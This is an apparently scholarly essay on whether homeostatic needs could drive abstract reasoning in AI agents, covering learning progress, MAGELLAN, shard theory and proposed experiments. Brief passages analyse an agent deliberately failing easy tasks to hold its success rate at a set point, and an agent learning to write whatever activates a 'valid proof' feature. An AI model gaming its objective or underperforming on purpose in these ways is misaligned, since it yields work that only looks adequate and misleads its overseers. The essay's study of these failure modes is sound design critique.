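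An experiment that Molinaro and Collins describe supports O'Reilly on this point. People chose one of two equally distant targets in a grid and had to reach it as fast as possible. Partway there, a disruption moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been faster, but they typically stuck with their original choice.

The link between goals and needs has less support. The simulated rat's goals were all things to eat or drink, so it never had to connect a need to anything abstract. A person collecting patterns on a screen might be meeting a need for approval or a sense of competence, but the pattern experiments measured neither. *Emotion*, an online textbook page on O'Reilly's more recent Rubicon model, gives each need a drive level, as Hull did, and includes social needs that it describes as especially important for flexible human thought. O'Reilly also expects models to need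 built-in states, such as satisfaction and disappointment, to keep them pursuing goals. These additions let the theory cover more behaviour, but Hebb's complaint applies to each one unless someone can measure the new need independently of the behaviour it explains.

The unsolved problems O'Reilly lists include how the brain determines that it has reached a goal, how something as abstract as money comes to act on the reward system, and how people acquire goals they have never had before. Juechems and Summerfield argue that if reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that people choose their goals for the reward. They suggest that some goals serve simpler needs and that others come from friends or advertising, but they admit that they do not know how people set their goals.

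## Why needs are hard to define for abstract thought

An engineer who builds a homeostatic agent has to specify its variables, their set points and how to measure them. This is easy when the variable is battery charge, but much harder when the agent is supposed to prove theorems or understand a subject.

### Measuring understanding

A robot can measure its battery's voltage, and an animal's stomach and hormones signal how much it has eaten. Understanding has no such sensor, so designers invent formulas for it and for related ideas, and their formulas disagree. Moerland and colleagues list several for "control", one of the appraisals that some emotional agents compute. One program counts how often the agent has been in its present state, another checks for obstacles, and another compares the agent's successes with its failures. Suppose a robot has stood in an empty corridor fifty times, trying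 to open a locked door, and has failed every time. The first two formulas would rate its control as high, while the third would rate it as zero. Moerland and colleagues call translating abstract cognitive concepts into widely accepted mathematics a fundamental challenge for the field.

Some formulas also require a quantity that is hard to estimate in abstract thought. One program in the same review defines the relevance of a situation as 1/(1 + d), where d is the agent's estimated distance from its goal. A robot four moves from its charger gets 0.2, and a robot one move away gets 0.5. The program finds d by planning a route, which works in a maze. Estimating d this way for a half-finished proof would require already having a good idea of how to finish it.

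Some abstract work does have a sensor. A proof checker verifies every step of a formally written proof, and programmers run tests on their code. But the checker classes the whole theorem as unproved until the last gap in the proof is closed. If proving the theorem were a need, that need would stay at 1 for months and then drop to 0, with no gradual reduction for an agent to learn from. The checker also doesn't measure whether the theorem was worth proving.

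### Meeting the need with easy work

Competence looks more promising, because a program can count its own successes. Suppose an agent must keep its success rate at 0.8. It succeeds on 95 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, and every task takes the same time. If it spends a fraction p of its time on hard tasks, its success rate is

0.95(1 − p) + 0.20p = 0.95 − 0.75p

This equals 0.8 when p is 0.2, so the agent meets its need exactly by spending a fifth of its time on hard tasks, whatever they are worth. If a solved hard task is worth 100 points and an easy one is worth 1, the agent earns about 476 points from 100 tasks at the set point, but would earn about 2,000 if it attempted only hard tasks.

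This hardly changes as the agent improves. If it learns to solve 30 per cent of the hard tasks, p rises only to 0.23. An agent with only easy tasks is above its set point, and it could return to it by deliberately failing about one in six of them. A designer could stop penalising success rates above 0.8, but then the agent could meet its need without attempting anything hard.

The weakness is that the variable averages over tasks the agent picks for itself. Learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a particular task, avoids this. Suppose practice has raised the agent's success rate from 94 to 95 per cent on easy tasks and from 10 to 20 per cent on hard ones, while its success rate on impossible tasks has stayed at zero. An agent that divides its time in proportion to progress spends about 91 per cent of it on the hard tasks and none on the impossible ones, and it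 leaves the hard tasks once it stops improving at them.

Rewarding learning progress also protects a curious agent from noise. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it never learns to predict the next picture. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding improvements in the agent's model instead. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because watching it doesn't improve the model. The paper cites evidence that people also monitor their own progress when they explore.

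Learning progress can be expressed as a reduction in a homeostatic need. If competence at each task has a set point of 1, practice that raises competence from 0.10 to 0.20 reduces the need from 0.9 to 0.8, and the reward of 0.1 equals the learning progress. So the agent with the 0.8 target failed because of the variable its designer chose, and a need for competence at each separate task would have worked better. The designer would then have to track a separate need for every task.

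Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) dealt with a long list of goals of this kind in *MAGELLAN*. They trained a small language model to act in a text world where it could pick up objects and grow plants, herbivores and carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible because something necessary was missing, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. A second copy of the model learned to predict the agent's chance of success at each goal, and the program measured progress by comparing the current prediction with an older one. Because a language model represents similar sentences in similar ways, practice at one goal also updated the predictions for related goals.

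After 500,000 attempts, this agent's success rate, averaged over eight training runs, was at least 90 per cent on every type of achievable goal. Agents that chose goals at random or tracked each goal separately did not reach that level. An agent that received expert groupings of the goals learned faster, because it could set aside the whole group of impossible goals at once.

Learning progress still doesn't measure what a task is worth. It also gives no guidance on a problem the agent has never solved, because the success rate stays at zero, just as it would for an impossible problem. Gaven and colleagues' agent got around this by choosing some goals at random. Late in training, when a fifth of its choices were random, it would have picked a carnivore goal this way about once in 5,000 attempts. That rate is workable when attempts take seconds, but not when each one is a year's work on a theorem.

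### Pointing at a concept the agent has yet to learn

A designer who wanted an agent to need valid proofs would also face the problem that a new agent has no concept of a proof for the drive to refer to. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that evolution mostly could not solve the same problem directly in people. A newborn has no concept of death, and the genes could not have specified in advance where the connections that make up that concept would form. Genes can connect a reward to signals from the eyes, which arrive at a predictable place, so they could build a crude detector for cute faces, but they cannot build a circuit that detects the thought of dying.

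People who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to detect the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in them. This counts against the possibility, which Turner considers, that important concepts always form in roughly the same place. Turner eventually put the chance that genes directly detect several such thoughts at about 3 per cent.

One reader replied that genes can set goals through bodily variables. Regulatory systems older than the brain already detect a shortage of food, so the genes only have to encode a preference for not being hungry, and learning then links kitchens and recipes to that preference. This homeostatic account works well for food. Turner accepted much of it but did not see how it would make love for one's family any easier to specify.

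Another reader suggested that an innate detector need only match the right concept roughly, and for long enough to train a better one. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow whatever large object it sees, normally its mother. Byrnes proposes that a simple visual circuit recognises something vaguely mother-like and uses it to train a predictor elsewhere in the brain. The training then stops permanently, and the predictor's output rewards the gosling for staying close. Goslings sometimes follow boots or boxes, so the first circuit must be very crude.

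In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes extends the idea to concepts that are harder to detect. An innate detector for skittering shapes triggers alarm, and a predictor learns what tends to accompany the alarm, until the word "spider" alone triggers it. Other people's feelings are even harder to detect. Byrnes suggests that when we notice another person, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so innate circuits can treat any feeling the cortex signals at that moment as the other person's. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but describes the specific social instincts built from them as speculative.

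All these solutions depend on an early sign that usually accompanies the concept. Skittering can be a sign of a spider, but a valid proof looks much like one with a mistake. Approval might serve as the sign, since a child who wants approval gets it for correct sums and may come to value being correct. This resembles shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward that strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend. A child who learned mathematics this way would value whatever had earned approval, which might be sounding confident rather than being correct. *Shard theory*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, objects that the theory neglects top-down influences on what people learn to value. Instructions seem to be one such influence, since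 Molinaro and Collins's participants learned from abstract patterns as soon as someone told them which pattern was the goal.

Unlike genes, engineers can inspect a network after training it. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in a language model's activity for 171 emotion words, and a designer might similarly find a direction for valid proofs and attach a drive to it. But this direction would be another rough sign of validity, and an agent trained to increase it could learn to write whatever activates it, whether or not it is valid.

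### Waiting for the payoff

An animal that shivers at a bell signalling cold benefits soon afterwards, when the cold arrives. Reasoning can take years to bring a benefit, and the thinker's hunger rises and falls thousands of times in between. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003 per cent of its value. Raising the factor to 0.99 preserves 37 per cent, but it also cuts the weight on the next deviation, 1 − γ, from 0.1 to 0.01, so the agent has less reason to deal with its needs promptly.

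Learning is also slow. In the example of the robot and its charger, value spread back by one move per run. Mathematicians usually want to prove a theorem only once, but at that rate an agent would have to complete a 100-step proof 100 times before its first step gained any value.

Agents can learn from predictions and subgoals before they reach their final goal. An animal can learn from a meal before digesting it because the taste predicts the effect. A feeling that a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a theorem) is promising could play the same role. If such feelings are added to the reward as potential-based shaping terms, the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell implies that bad guesses may slow learning but do not change the best policy.

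Gershman's *Subjective functions* (2025) adds that an agent that first chooses a goal and then pursues it has a much smaller problem to solve at any one time. However, it may persist with a poor goal, as people do.

Learned values and planning probably do solve the problem of delay, but they also guide the reasoning, so the need only supplies a reward at the end. A designer could replace that reward with a 1 for a correct proof, and the rest of the agent would work exactly as before. An animal's tastes are also easier to correct than a mathematician's hunches, because the body responds to a meal within hours and the animal soon eats again, while a promising lemma may go untested for decades.

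### Goals without a point of enough

A homeostatic need has a set point, above which more becomes unwelcome. Knowledge, skill and mathematical results seem to have no such level. Gershman gives the example of Bruce Masters, who in 2014 held the record for the most pubs visited, with 46,495, so any set point he had for pub visits was evidently high. Moerland and colleagues say it is unclear whether variables such as novelty behave homeostatically at all.

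A designer can always put the set point out of reach, but it then has little effect on the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent's set point is a million theorems, its drive is the squared shortfall, and its reward is the reduction in drive. The agent receives 1,999,999 for the first theorem and 1,999,801 for the hundredth, which is only about 0.01% less. It therefore behaves almost exactly like an agent that collects as many theorems as it can.

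Gershman's proposal puts the point of enough in each individual goal. An agent that chose its goals by value would keep choosing the nearest one it could achieve, such as a maze it had already solved. Gershman's agent instead prefers goals that should turn out better than it now estimates:

U = V − V̂

V is the value the agent would actually get from pursuing the goal, V̂ is its estimate of that value, and U is the difference, V − V̂. If the agent correctly values a familiar maze at 0.9, then U is 0. If a new puzzle has a value of 0.6 and the agent estimates only 0.2, then U is 0.4, so it picks the puzzle. As it masters the puzzle, its estimate catches up and the attraction disappears. The agent also gains nothing by deciding that every goal is highly valuable, because its estimates would rise to match. Gershman connects this to evidence that people soon get used to good fortune, including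 a study in which lottery winners were no happier than others.

This explains well why people lose interest in a solved puzzle. But that loss of interest resembles boredom more than satiety, because thirst comes back after a few hours and a solved maze does not become interesting again. The agent also has to know that its estimate of 0.2 is too low, but an agent that knew this could simply raise the estimate. Past learning progress is a rough guide to which estimates are likely to rise. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

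### What would count against the theory

Kelkar proposes describing every goal and thought as a regulated variable, including fear, whose set point would be an expectation of safety. But if every goal counts as a set point, the theory rules nothing out. Gershman points out that a designer can also treat hunger as part of the environment, which makes a homeostatic agent an ordinary reinforcement learner with more states. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so no observation can favour one over the other.

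A claim that a need drives behaviour becomes testable when someone names a variable, and a way to measure it, before looking at the behaviour it should explain. If mathematicians work to satisfy a general need for competence, a morning of successful crosswords should reduce the time they spend on a theorem that afternoon, and a morning of failures should increase it. If they work just as long either way, or longer after success, that counts against the claim. A defender could reply that crosswords meet a different need, but would have to say in advance which activities meet the need for competence. Liu and colleagues' experiments with mice supported a need for company through a test of this kind, since time alone increased the animals' contact with other mice and a cloth-lined tunnel partly replaced that contact.

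The test is easier to run on an artificial agent because a researcher can hold the variable at its set point and see whether the agent still pursues the goal. The agent might continue out of habit, so the researcher should also train a second agent with the variable fixed from the start. If that agent learns to pursue the goal equally well, the need was not responsible.

### Proofs without needs

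Language models are far better at abstract reasoning than any homeostatic agent. They now solve mathematical problems that had been open for years, sometimes with machine-checkable proofs.

Developers usually train language models to predict text and then reward them for answers that a program or another model can check. Neither stage needs an internal variable that runs low. A model's tendency to work on proofs does not fall after it proves a theorem or rise after a month without mathematics.

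These results show that an agent can be good at abstract reasoning without having needs, but not that such reasoning could have arisen without them, because the models learned from the writing of people who needed food, sleep and the respect of their colleagues. People also usually choose the problems that the models work on.

### Choosing what to work on

Needs might still help an agent that has to find its own problems. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that large models have transformed how machines learn from data, but deciding which data to collect remains a significant challenge. A need returns without anyone repeating an instruction, and the agent can stop when the need is met. A machine left alone for ten years with needs for power, repairs and new information would always have a reason to do something, and a reason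 to switch when it had spent enough time on one activity.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) makes a related case for bodily regulation. Zare accepts that language models contain representations of emotion that affect their behaviour, but argues that a lasting character requires more. Events must be good or bad for the system itself, and Zare thinks they would be if it had a body to regulate. The system must also retain its emotional history and have a model of itself that ties this history to stable values. Zare does not claim to prove that no other design could work. A model with a permanent memory and a fixed set of principles might behave consistently for years without a body, and only an experiment could show whether regulation adds anything. Zare also grants that a system could meet all these conditions and still organise itself around indefensible aims.

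The closest experiments compare signals other than needs. Gaven and colleagues tested their agents by suddenly replacing every goal with one the agents had never seen. When this happened while the agents were learning to grow carnivores, the agent that predicted its own progress kept improving. It did better than an agent that tracked each goal separately and about as well as one that used expert-defined groups of goals. When the change came while the agents were making no progress on any goal, the agent with expert-defined groups found new learnable goals sooner. This is good evidence that a self-generated signal can help a language-model agent choose among goals. But the researchers wrote the goals and the test for success, and no level of progress counted as enough.

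*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared rewards for novelty and information with a reward for empowerment, the agent's influence over its future. Each did better in some situations, and in the simpler of the two agents tested, combining information and empowerment balanced exploration and safety better. An agent with several needs might benefit from a similar mixture, though none of these rewards had a set point. The researchers suggest adjusting the mixture to suit the environment, and regulated needs would be one way to do that.

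*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an experiment closer to homeostasis. Agents driven by curiosity or empowerment can settle into a stable but unproductive routine, so the experiment would limit their resources until they can't sustain it. The article has no results yet. Even a positive result would show that scarcity in the environment is useful, but an agent could learn to handle scarcity without set points of its own.

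A more direct test would give three copies of a language-model agent the same problems and computing budget for several months, and change the available problems halfway through. The first copy would choose its work by regulating needs for novelty and competence, and the second by learning progress. The third would follow a fixed timetable that gave each kind of work the same share of time as the first copy did. If the third copy's work was as good as the first copy's and it recovered from the change as quickly, the needs would have contributed only a sensible division of time, which a designer could have written down in advance.
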